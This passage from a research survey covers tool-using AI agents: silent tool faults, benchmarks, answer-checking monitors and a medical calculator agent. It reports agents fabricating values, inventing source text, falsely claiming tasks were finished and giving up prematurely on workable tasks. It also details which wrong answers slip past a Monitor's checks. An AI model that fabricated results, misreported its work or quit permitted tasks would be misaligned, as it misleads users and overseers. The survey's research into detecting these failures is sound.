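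The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family. The reasoning models reported problems less often (by 9.3 points) but changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), and recovered about equally often. Kaynar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because when they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% while the share of correct answers stayed the same. The two results may be compatible, since Kraishan counted only problems that an agent mentioned in its text, and a reasoning model could notice a problem without mentioning it.

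Simple instructions did little to help with silent faults in either study. Kraishan told one pair of models to check each result, and their detection rate for altered values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. With this instruction, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when a permission was denied. When the data was partial, it went from 38% to 40%; an agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to apply the instruction.

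### Checking the answer with code

Kaynar and colleagues then added a Monitor, which uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agent. Once an error appears, the Monitor reviews each step and can give advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never work. It also checks the final answer, mostly with ordinary code:

1. **Are the stated values in the tool output?** The code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in everything the tools returned. If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate it.
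2. **Can the total be recomputed?** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code works it out again from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the Monitor rejects an answer for containing unknown values, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
3. **Has the question drifted?** Claude judges whether the agent has answered a materially different question. Its prompt tells it not to judge the numbers.

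An agent whose answer fails gets an explanation and one chance to revise.

An early version of the check only asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, because the model could not reliably tell them apart. The version with code did better.

| Version | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct | Fabricated, partial data only |
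|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% | 38.3% |
| Full Monitor | 10.8% | 33.0% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| Without the drift check | 13.4% | 31.9% | 54.7% | 40.7% |

The two Llama models gained the most, with about 20 more correct answers per hundred runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

It isn't clear how much of the overall gain comes from the checks. The Monitor also gives advice from a stronger model while the agent works, and no condition included the advice without the checks. After a rejection, the agent also gets another attempt, which can improve answers by itself, as the comparison of verification prompts with ordinary second attempts showed.

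The last column of the table shows where the checks are weak. The agent that reported $32,000 would pass all three checks, because adding up the rows it had retrieved gives $32,000 again. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial success, the Monitor never acted because no error had appeared. The first check also rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the tool output, so an answer with one genuine value can pass even if another is false.

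### When the checker has the same incomplete data

A model that checks an answer against truncated output, like code that does the same, can miss errors that only the omitted data would reveal. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive. The assistant's date search returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", even for a year with 4,772 matches.

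Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on this kind of misleading output, such as a claim that the archive held exactly 20 documents from that year. Three models judged whether the output supported each answer, and all three accepted all 30. When the output stated its limits, for example by giving the full number of matches, all three models rejected all 30 answers.

The clearer output also helped the agents that wrote the answers. The share of answers with unsupported claims about totals fell from 62% to zero, although the new wording included some instructions as well as the missing facts.

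Models don't always take a tool's documented limits into account. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes office agents with a search tool that returns at most five results. The tool's documentation gives this limit, but a model that receives five calendar events may still assume there are no others.

Software between the tool and the model can also shorten results. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) reports that in 720 runs of one agent system, the software shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. One field in those shortened results reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls. A developer can prevent this kind of failure more easily than a checker can detect it, by having the wrapper output the total number of rows and the number returned.

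### Learning what a normal result looks like

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, check each tool result as it arrives instead of waiting for the final answer. Their program examines clean runs of a tool and keeps any rule that holds in every example. These rules, called outcome contracts, might require that a price is positive, that an order's status is one of a few words, that the result repeats the flight number from the request, or that two fields satisfy y = αx + β. If a result breaks a rule, the agent still receives the result, along with a note that identifies the broken rule and lists other tools to try.

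With these notes, four models completed 28.1% of workflows that had silent faults, up from 10.9%. The list of tools in the notes seems to account for most of the benefit. In a separate test with 114 model-workflow pairs, agents completed 29 without notes, 30 with a bare warning on every result, and 43 when the warning included the list.

The faults in the main tests may have suited the kinds of rule the program can learn. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore had an author who hadn't seen the rules write eight new types of fault, based on a published list of real incidents. The program caught about 46% of these faults. It caught 25 of the 30 (83%) that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of the 27 (22%) that corrupted plausible text and none of the eight truncated results in that run.

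The notes didn't raise the completion rate on these incident-based faults, partly because agents already completed about two-thirds of the workflows without them. Runs could also count as completed despite errors. Without the notes, corrupted values spread to a later call or the final answer in 27 of the 122 runs where this could be observed, and 17 of those 27 still counted as completed.

False alarms were rare. The program flagged 0.8% of 53,078 recorded responses from public APIs, and some of those flags pointed to real errors.

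*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) uses a model's probabilities, rather than learned rules, to score how likely each result is given the tool's schema and the conversation. Incomplete results and direct contradictions stood out as unlikely, but a falsified status could look normal and still lead the agent to change something.

Another kind of check is based on which tools ran, not on the values. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, built one after a model gave the right figures for electronic components without opening the datasheets. A formatting setting had disabled its tools, and it had invented the source text. Their code flags an answer if the agent never opened the document or never used the search or table tools. It raised no flags on 207 clean runs and caught all 50 planted faults, but each fault was created by withholding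 the tools that the code checks for. Ye and Lin didn't measure how well it detects an agent that calls the right tools and still gets the answer wrong.

### Right number, wrong source

Searching the tool output for a number shows only that the number appears somewhere in it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A simple search accepted 87% to 95% of these numbers. In one case, a reported score of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, and the closest was a configuration setting.

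Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter check that compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the file. It then repeats the comparison with decoy numbers close in value, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The check certifies the claim only if the words around the real number match well enough and match better than those around every decoy.

The automatic check certified 85 claims, of which 78 (92%) were traceable to the right source. But these 85 were only 23% of all claims, and most of the uncertified claims were traceable too, so a developer could use the check to approve some numbers automatically but not to reject the rest. A language model given the same evidence approved more of the traceable claims than the check did, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

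The strongest current models make this kind of mistake as well. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about company filings. GPT-6 Astra reported that an investment group held 256 shares in a company, but the group held 2,854,645, and 256 was the holding of one firm in the group. Between 7% and 22% of the agents' claims failed at least one check. In 67.5% to 81.8% of those failures, the digits matched the source or the arithmetic was correct, but the claim gave the number the wrong company, period, unit or other meaning.

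### Would these checks catch pounds entered as kilograms?

In the earlier example, a hospital record gives a weight of 158.7 pounds, but the agent enters it as kilograms, and the calculator returns 154 mL/min instead of 70. No error appears, so the Monitor in RetryRealistic might never act. Even if the checks did run, the answer would probably pass all of them.

| Check | Why 154 mL/min passes |
|---|---|
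| Search the tool output for the value | The calculator returned 154 |
| Recompute the result | The formula gives 154 again if the code reuses 158.7 |
| Look for a change of question | The answer is still a creatinine clearance |
| Apply rules learned from clean runs | The result is a positive number in the usual format |
| Check which tools ran | The agent looked up the record and called the right calculator |
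| Match the number to its source | 154 is the calculator's result for this patient |

Most of these checks would also miss a creatinine value taken from the wrong column or a weight that the model invented during a retry, because they compare the answer with the calculator's output, which is already wrong in both cases. The first check would catch an agent that misread 154 as 145.

To catch the pounds error, a check has to compare the unit in the record with the unit the calculator expects. In *NumTrace*, which includes such a check, Claude Opus 5.5 read a table in dollars as if it were in thousands and turned $542 into "$0.54 million". The digits matched, but the answer failed the unit check. Zhu and colleagues could run that check because they had worked out the right unit for each figure beforehand. A hospital could run a similar check if its records label weights as pounds and the calculator's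 definition specifies kilograms.

It may be safer to leave all unit conversion to code. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values from published graphs. One graph showed the square of a quantity, and sometimes both the model and the code took the square root, or neither did, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100 million. The model now returns the number as printed and names the quantity, and only the code converts it. The error on that graph fell to about 10%.

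For the doctor's agent, this would mean passing "158.7" and "pounds" to a wrapper that does the conversion. The model could still mislabel the weight as kilograms. The dark-matter system guards against wrong labels by checking whether each number is a plausible size, which works because squaring a very small number makes it far smaller. Pounds and kilograms differ only by a factor of 2.2, so a size check could miss the error. For example, a patient who weighs 40 kg would be recorded as 88 pounds, and 88 kg is an ordinary weight for an adult.

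## Whole-task benchmarks: which stage fails most often

An evaluator can find out which step of a task fails by running the same tasks under different conditions. If the agent receives only the right tools, any failure must come from planning, calling the tools or reporting the results. If it then has to search the full library, the drop in its score measures the combined effect of finding and choosing tools. Giving it the right tools mixed with distractors separates these two effects, because the agent has to choose tools but not search for them.

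### The same tasks with and without search

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 tasks about a simulated shop, with 1,665 tools. Every task needs at least five different tool calls. In October 2026, *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* added 232 tools from another benchmark, making a library of 1,897, and tested three models on 75 of the tasks. A run succeeded if the agent gave the right answer and correctly called every tool on at least one valid route to it.

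| Tools available | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right tools | 76.0% | 100% | 100% |
| The right tools plus about 40 distractors | 48.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| 50 tools from one search | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 tools from one search | 18.7% | 30.7% | 22.7% |
| Repeated searches (MCP-Zero) | 18.7% | 37.3% | 32.0% |
| Repeated searches and branches (BRIA) | 22.7% | 37.3% | 38.7% |

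The second and third rows give the clearest comparison because both lists had roughly 50 tools. Gemini succeeded on 96% of tasks when the list included all the right tools and on none when the list came from a single search. The distractors weren't easy to dismiss, since they were faulty or misleading stand-ins for the right tools.

The balance was different for GPT-6 Luna. Its score fell 28 points when distractors were added and another 25 when it had to search, even with BRIA, the best method. It also failed 18 of the 75 tasks when given only the right tools. In 15 of those failures, it stopped early because it concluded that no available tool could complete the task.

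### Why one search misses the later tools

In one task, a user supplies a shipment ID and a customer's name and asks when a refund was completed. The answer takes five steps:

1. Use the shipment ID to find the order.
2. Use the order to find the return request.
3. Use the return request to find the shop's internal review.
4. Use the review's audit ID to find the finance department's refund transaction.
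5. Use the transaction to find the refund time.

The agent can't skip a step, because each tool needs an identifier that the previous one returns. A search based on the request might find the shipment tool, and perhaps the refund-time tool. But it is unlikely to rank the step 4 tool highly, because that tool takes a return audit ID and returns a transaction ID, while the request is about a shipment and a refund time.

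BRIA searches again whenever the agent lacks a tool. The agent describes its goal, the inputs it has, the output it needs and the subject area. After step 3, it can ask for a tool that turns an audit ID into a transaction ID. This request is much closer to the missing tool's definition than the user's question was.

With GPT-6 Luna on all 327 tasks, these searches found 57.0% of the right tools, compared with 44.0% for MCP-Zero, an earlier method that also lets the agent request tools as it works. BRIA found every tool on at least one valid route for 83 tasks and succeeded on 81.9% of them. Its overall success rate was 24.2%, so about 94% of its failures were on tasks for which it never found a complete route. (By the same figures, it also succeeded on about 11 such tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a scoring rule that requires a complete route.)

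### Trying candidates in separate branches

BRIA stands for "branch, inspect, adopt". When two or more candidates might meet the same need, the agent can open a separate branch for each. Each branch receives the task and the results of earlier tool calls, then searches and calls tools without seeing the other branches. It must cite at least one successful call of its own to support its conclusion. A controller program checks that the cited result came from that branch, but not that it supports the conclusion. The agent then compares the branches and keeps only the useful results, which keeps failed attempts out of its context.

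Branching helped when one question about a video game purchase didn't specify where the records were. One branch searched a film database and found nothing. The other searched a shop's database and found the game, its price and the payment method. MCP-Zero tried one source at a time, found a purchase record with no game title, and stopped without answering.

With BRIA, each of the 75 shop tasks used 0.7 to 1.0 million input tokens, depending on the model. That is expensive, but it is less than half of what MCP-Zero used. Branches also have to be limited to tools that only read data, because otherwise several branches could each place an order.

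Branching added little on the shop tasks. BRIA opened branches on only 24.5% of them, and it solved three more of the 75 tasks than MCP-Zero with GPT-6 Luna, five more with GLM and the same number with Gemini. Keeping the results of every branch instead of letting the agent select among them did not change two models' scores, and GPT-6 Luna solved one more task. Leaving out tools the agent has already seen when it repeats a search is a simpler feature of BRIA that seems to have mattered more. Without it, GPT-6 Luna solved 12 tasks instead of 17.

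### Did search fail, or did the agent ignore what it found?

Liu and colleagues used the same tasks but attributed more of the failures to tool choice. Their agents could also search repeatedly. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.1% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 51.9%, much higher than BRIA's scores even though the models are older. The search tool may explain much of the gap, because it matched requests to the kinds of information each tool takes and returns, whereas BRIA used embedding search. The scoring rules also differed.

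In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never progressed again. Across the failed runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, 78.0% of unhelpful calls came after the agent had found a tool that would have moved the task forward. Agents tended to use tools from their latest searches, even when an earlier search had found a more useful one.

The two accounts are compatible. In the refund task, an agent might have the tool for step 2 but not yet the one for step 4. If it calls the wrong tool at step 2 and gives up, Liu and colleagues would record a bad choice, while a count of complete routes would show missing tools because the agent never searched for the later ones. Logs alone therefore can't cleanly separate search failures from choice failures on long tasks, which is why tests that supply the right tools are useful.

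Liu and colleagues also replaced some tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one working route. Some replacements returned an error, some did a related but different job, and some silently returned nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna". Of the three faults, silent failures hurt every model in this comparison the most. When only the longest route still worked, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 11.4%. Telling agents to continue whenever they stopped with a wrong answer, up to five times per task, raised most models' scores by less than five points.

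### When showing every tool works better

The benefits of tool search don't always justify the loss in accuracy. *ComplexMCP* has 47 tasks in simulated apps, such as those for messaging, shopping and flights, with more than 300 tools. As the researchers added distractors, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely kept their performance, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 declined markedly once there were more than 300 tools. *ComplexMCP* then compares showing every tool with searching for tools.

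| Tools shown | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| 30 from one search | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| 60 from one search | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Repeated searches during the task | 36.9% | 25.5% |

Hidden steps are again a likely reason. To send a message, an agent may first have to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact. An agent given the whole library can work out that it needs tools for these steps. The full list adds about 30,000 tokens every time the model runs, or roughly 360,000 over a typical task.

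Even the best model did far worse than the human volunteers, who used the same tools and succeeded 93.6% of the time. One reason is that agents often gave up after a temporary error that a retry might have cleared. The researchers call this "strategic defeatism" and found it especially common in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. GPT-5.1 succeeded on only 19.1% of tasks and averaged 2.6 valid calls per task, compared with about 10 for both Gemini 3 Flash and the volunteers.

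Agents also assumed that an app started out empty. In one case, a shopping cart already contained a banana, and the agent added the items it needed and checked out without first looking at the cart's contents. The user could end up with an unwanted banana even if every call ran normally.

### Counting the causes of failure

Other benchmarks sort failed runs by cause, and their results differ enormously.

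*ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to use nearly 47,000 APIs. Each tool has a short code, and the model learns to select a tool by writing its code instead of searching a library. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 71% of failures on tasks that needed one tool and 95% on the hardest tasks, which combined tools from different categories.

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 95 everyday tasks with 527 tools from 70 MCP servers. People then classified 60 failed runs by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a small sample. In half of them, the agent described what it needed adequately but the search didn't return the right tool, which fits the low scores on ToolRet. For example, an agent asked for a tool to convert a YouTube video to MP3, and the search missed a downloader whose description mentioned extracting "audio tracks".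 Another 13% of failures came from poor search queries, such as a request for one tool that could both summarise the news and save it as a PDF. In 18%, the agent called the right tool incorrectly. Timeouts and other problems caused the rest.

Choosing the wrong tool was a much smaller problem in *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with real MCP servers. Software classified about 6,900 failures, of which 9.0% were wrong tool choices and 18.7% were cases of stopping early. In total, 63.3% of the failures were in understanding the task, deciding when to stop or interpreting the results, rather than in using tools.

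| Benchmark | Models classified | How they got their tools | Wrong tool chosen | Search failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolWeaver | Llama 3 8B | Wrote a tool's code from memory | 71–95% | Not applicable |
| LiveMCPBench | Two Claude 4 models | Searched 527 tools | No separate category | 50% |
| MCP-Atlas | 20 models | Received 6 to 37, including the right ones | 9.0% | Not applicable |

### Why the shares differ

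**The set-up determines which errors are possible.** Search can't fail in MCP-Atlas because every list includes the right tools. In ToolWeaver, finding and choosing a tool are one step, so any mistake in that step counts as a wrong tool.

Where runs fail also depends on how strong the model is. In MCP-Atlas, wrong tools caused 14.1% of Kimi K2.5's failures but only 1.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The older o3 Pro called no tools in 40.1% of its failed runs.

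An error can account for a larger share of one model's failures without happening more often. Combining tool results incorrectly caused 25.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 8.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But Opus failed 20.9% of all tasks and Haiku failed 59.8%, so this error caused each model to fail about 5% of tasks. The share was larger for Opus because it made fewer errors of other kinds.

**Counting only the first error undercounts errors at later stages.** Fang and colleagues compared each run with a single reference solution, checking the number of steps, then the tool, then the parameters, and recorded only the first error. On the hardest tasks, wrong parameters made up 4.9% of failures, but they point out that this figure is artificially low because the model rarely got past choosing the tool. Fixing tool choice would therefore reveal more parameter errors. The first mismatch also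 may not have caused the failure, since an agent can choose a different but suitable tool and go wrong later.

In the refund task, different evaluation methods can give the same failed run different labels. Suppose the search misses the tool for step 4, so the agent calls an unrelated finance tool, gets nothing useful and makes up a refund time. An evaluator looking for the first cause would blame search. One comparing tool calls with a reference solution would record a wrong tool, and one reading only the final answer would record an invented fact.

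### Right answers by the wrong route

Bandi and colleagues score only the facts in the final answer, and a run passes if it covers at least 75% of them. This is fair to agents that find a valid alternative to the reference solution. It may also help explain an odd result in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, where Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 72.2% on MCP-Atlas tasks when given only the right tools but 89.8% when it searched with BRIA. The tools counted as right may not include every tool that can lead to the answer, although the paper suggests that BRIA also helps agents avoid mistakes when using tools.

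If a benchmark checks only final answers, an agent can pass by luck or from memory. Suppose a 70-year-old man weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL. An agent that swaps his age and weight when entering them will still get the right creatinine clearance, 68 mL/min. The benchmark would count this as a success, but the same mistake would give a wrong answer for most other patients.

Evaluators can reduce this problem in several ways. Liu and colleagues filled their simulated shop with data that a model can't guess, and they check that the answer comes from a valid tool result. In ComplexMCP, a program compares the final state of the apps with the intended one, so an agent fails if it completes the task but also buys an extra banana. Mo and colleagues used a model to judge their runs and instructed it to fail any answer that came from the agent's own knowledge. But that judge agreed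 with people only about 80% of the time, and some of its mistakes came from accepting agents' false reports that the task was finished.

Stricter scoring rules can also reject good answers. PlanBench-XL's original scoring rejects any answer that includes a value from one of the faulty replacement tools. GLM-5.3 Flash often gave the correct answer but also mentioned the misleading values it had found, so the original scoring would have rejected those answers. The BRIA researchers dropped that rule, which is another reason their scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

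## A case in medicine: agents that use clinical calculators

Most of the benchmarks so far gave the agent a finished library whose tools worked unless a researcher broke them. The tools of the medical agent AgentMD may be faulty from the start, because a language model also wrote them. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) follow the system from drafting the calculators to running them on hospital notes, and report errors at several steps. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but its experiments used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve with the same design.

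### How AgentMD builds and uses its library

A clinical calculator turns facts about a patient into a number, such as a risk of death or a drug dose, that helps a doctor decide what to do. Many exist only as formulas or point scores in journal articles. To collect them, AgentMD searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, and found 339,952 articles from January 2000 to April 2023. GPT-3.5 screened the titles and abstracts and kept 33,033 articles that seemed to describe a new risk score. From these, GPT-4 drafted 24,190 calculators, each with eligibility criteria, Python functions and a guide to interpreting the result.

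GPT-4 then checked each draft against its abstract using six questions, such as whether the parameters matched and whether the code was free of bugs. Of the drafts, 2,164 (9%) passed all six checks. Jin and colleagues call this library of calculators RiskCalcs.

Given a description of a patient, AgentMD uses MedCPT, an embedding model for medical text, to retrieve the ten closest calculators. The language model then chooses one and writes Python code to run it. If the interpreter returns an error message, the model can revise the code, but code that runs and gives a wrong number produces no error message.

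Patient notes often lack a value that the calculator needs. AgentMD should then work out the best and worst cases and report a range. The HEART score, for example, estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event in people with chest pain. It gives up to two points for each of five items, including the level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. If the other four items add up to 3 and the note has no troponin result, the true score could be anything from 3 to 5, which covers both low risk (0 to 3) and moderate risk (4 to 6). An agent that assumed a normal troponin would report a score of 3, making the patient appear to be at low risk.

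### Errors in calculators written by a model

Three annotators checked 100 of the calculators, the 50 most cited in the library and 50 chosen at random from the rest. Average correctness was 87.6% for the computing logic and 89.0% for the interpretation of results. These averages seem to count a partly correct calculator as half right. An earlier preprint, *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), breaks down the figure for logic into 83% correct and 8% partly correct, which leaves 9% wrong.

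GPT-4 had approved every one of these calculators, but it could check each one only against the abstract. The annotators judged 8% of the abstracts unsuitable for writing a calculator and found that another 10% lacked some of the necessary detail. In such cases GPT-4 could complete a calculator only by filling the gaps itself, and its review didn't catch this.

The most common problem with the logic was that a calculator had no Python function that could run, which would cause a visible error. A wrong weight or threshold would instead produce a wrong result without any error message.

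The researchers tested the calculations on patient values made up by GPT-4, with five sets for each of the 100 calculators. AgentMD's results differed from an annotator's hand calculations in 42 of 500 cases (8.4%). The researchers also wrote 100 harder sets for ten of the calculators, with values close to decision boundaries, and AgentMD failed 16% of those. Such values can reveal mistakes that don't show up with ordinary ones. For example, if a score should add a point at age 65 and the code adds it only above 65, the error affects only patients who are exactly 65. But because the harder test covered just ten calculators, one or two faulty ones could account for most of the failures.

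**Most of these checks had no independent reference.** According to the preprint, 87 of the 500 results matched an online version of the calculator. Another 371 matched only the annotator's calculation from the abstract, so an error or omission in the abstract could have led both the annotator and the calculator to the same wrong number. The annotators found no online version for 96% of the randomly chosen calculators. An automatically built library is most useful for calculators that nobody else has implemented, which are also the hardest to check.

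A later system, described in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), also works without a fixed, hand-built library. It treats building the tool, finding the medical rule, reading the patient's note and formatting the answer as separate steps, which makes it easier to trace an error to one of them.

### What the 87.7% score leaves out

AgentMD's best-known result comes from RiskQA, a set of 350 multiple-choice questions in the style of a medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient without naming the calculator needed. AgentMD with GPT-4 answered 87.7% correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step without the library.

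| Step | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator logic | 100 calculators | 87.6% average correctness |
| Calculation | 500 sets of values | 8.4% disagreed with manual results |
| Search ranks the right calculator first | 350 questions | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 selects the right calculator from the top ten | 350 questions | 82.3% |
| Final answer | 350 questions | 87.7% |

The agent chose the wrong calculator on 62 questions, either because search missed the right one or because GPT-4 did not pick it. It still answered 26 of them correctly. By subtraction, it was right on 281 of the 288 questions (97.6%) for which it had the right calculator. Wrong selections therefore led to 36 of its 43 wrong answers.

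Jin and colleagues take the 26 correct answers as a sign that different calculators often give overlapping results. That may be part of the explanation, but 26 out of 62 is 41.9%, almost exactly the score GPT-4 got with no calculators, so it could have reached many of those answers from its own knowledge or by guessing. In practice, a doctor who received a score from the wrong calculator would have no answer options to help correct it.

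A weaker model can also choose less accurately than the search alone. GPT-3.5 selected the right calculator for 66.3% of the questions and would have done better by always taking the top search result.

The 87.7% score doesn't reflect errors in the library because the questions came only from calculators whose logic and interpretation the annotators had found correct. The researchers used 350 of the 500 sets of patient values. A user of the full library could also get a faulty calculator. If 8.4% of calculations are wrong, independently of the other errors, the score would fall to about 80%. This estimate is rough because a slightly wrong number can still lead to the right option.

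GPT-4 wrote each question from a single calculator's inputs, which probably helped the search too, because the description includes every value the calculator needs and is likely to use similar terms. A real note may run to several pages, describe conditions unrelated to the calculation, and omit half the inputs. But as in the retrieval tests, counting only one calculator as right could make selection look worse than it is.

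### From exam questions to emergency notes

Jin and colleagues also ran AgentMD on 698 notes from the emergency department at Yale Medicine. Physicians had picked 16 common calculators, and AgentMD was given all of them at once, so the test involved no search. For each calculator, two physicians reviewed the five patients AgentMD ranked at highest risk, for a total of 80 cases.

They judged 80.6% of the patients eligible for the calculator and 10.6% ineligible, with the rest partly eligible. Where the patient was at least partly eligible, they rated 28.5% of the calculations partly correct and 52.3% correct, far below the 97.6% on exam questions with the right calculator. The HEART score and the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which helps decide whether an injured patient needs a neck X-ray, did worst because AgentMD made wrong assumptions about missing values. The instruction to report a range didn't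 reliably prevent this.

The 52.3% may be too low for a typical patient. If AgentMD makes a wrong assumption that raises a patient's score, the patient moves up the ranking and is more likely to be among the five that the physicians review. But the same design hides errors that lower a score, because a high-risk patient who wrongly gets a low score ranks too low to be reviewed.

### Why a code interpreter is not enough

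Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025) compared ways to help models do clinical calculations. Ahn (2026) reports in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* that purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT. A code interpreter or retrieval of reference text alone helped less. According to the team's summary, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, the study covered 48 calculations, and the researchers built the tools specifically for AI systems. The result therefore shows the value of a small, carefully made set of tools, but doesn't show the value of a library of thousands written by a model.

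*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why an interpreter falls short. It tested models on 1,047 patient notes and 55 common calculators. Each question states which value to calculate, so the model doesn't have to choose a calculator, but it does have to recall the formula or scoring rules, extract the right values from the note, and do the arithmetic. The table shows GPT-4's results when it reasoned step by step, with and without a worked example for the same calculator.

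| Outcome | No example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or rules | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong values from the note | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |
| Correct | 38% | 51% |

A code interpreter mainly prevents arithmetic errors, while a clinical calculator also supplies the formula, and errors in the formula were the larger problem. Neither tool corrects a value that the model has misread in the clinical note.

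Khandekar and colleagues recorded only the earliest error in each answer, which hides later ones, so the example didn't necessarily make GPT-4 worse at arithmetic. GPT-4 also sorted the errors, with 89% accuracy in a manual check of 200 cases.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5% by adding the calculator's specification to the prompt, with no special training. Instructions for extracting values and calculating step by step added only half a percentage point. GPT-5.2, with search and tools, then solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had still failed. If GPT-5.2 would also have solved every case that GLM-4.6V got right, its accuracy would be at least 94.7%. Krohn-Grimberghe therefore argues that the benchmark mostly tests whether models remember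 formulas and calculate precisely, and that it should become a test of tool use.

Supplying the formula helps less when the score depends on clinical judgment. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves the formula and has the model write Python to apply it. The system raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 43.9% to 64.4% on questions with an equation, but only from 43.1% to 51.0% on questions with a point score. A single worked example raised accuracy on the point-score questions to 62.2%. To apply a point score, the model may have to decide whether "trace ascites", a small amount of fluid in the abdomen, counts as ascites. Writing Python helps the model add up the points but doesn't help with that decision. The worked example shows how someone else turned a patient's note into points.

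### Choosing a calculator for a real case

MedCalc-Bench does not test the choice of calculator, although choosing the wrong one caused most of AgentMD's wrong answers on RiskQA. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested that choice in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*. They took published case reports in which doctors had used one of 35 popular calculators, and they cut each report off before the calculator appeared. Models and people then chose from four calculators and "None of the above".

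OpenAI's o1, the best of nine models, answered 75.4% of the 1,009 questions correctly. Two medical trainees also answered 100 of these questions. They scored 90.0% and 69.0%, while o1 scored 66.0% on the same 100. The trainees gave the same answer on only 69 of the 100 questions, and their scores are too far apart to provide a single human standard.

Wan and colleagues traced about half of the strongest models' errors to misunderstanding the case and only 7.1% to wrong knowledge of a calculator. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes treated a patient who already had a score for organ failure as not needing another, although doctors may repeat the score as the patient's condition changes. In many of the other cases counted as errors, the model chose a reasonable alternative to the calculator that the original doctors had used.

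**This test leaves out the hardest choices.** The researchers kept calculators with similar purposes from appearing together, so a model never had to choose between, for example, two pneumonia severity scores. An embedding search tends to return similar calculators together. Even so, o1 did worse on this test than the much older GPT-4 did when choosing from ten calculators in RiskQA. Ambiguous answers may explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that RiskQA's generated questions were easier than real cases.

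*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the task even more realistic. Its 118 tasks describe what a doctor wants to know, such as how serious a patient's chest pain is, without naming any calculators. Most of the information is in a simulated hospital database, which the agents can query. They can also search the web for formulas and run Python, but they have no ready-made calculators.

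| Model | Right calculators selected | Patient data found | Correct results | Python calls per task | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% | 3.93 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 55.5% | 26.5% | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| CalcMate-30B | 65.7% | 75.3% | 20.1% | 8.21 | 8.49 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best results of the 23 existing models, yet it searched the web only about once every twelve tasks, so it must have recalled nearly all the formulas from memory. Zhu and colleagues trained their own model, CalcMate, to look up each formula and run code for each calculation. The training raised the smallest version's share of correct results from 3.1% to 15.0%. The larger CalcMate still got fewer results right than GPT-5, which regularly queried the database but rarely searched the web or ran Python. Looking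 up formulas and running code more often therefore didn't make up for a weaker model.

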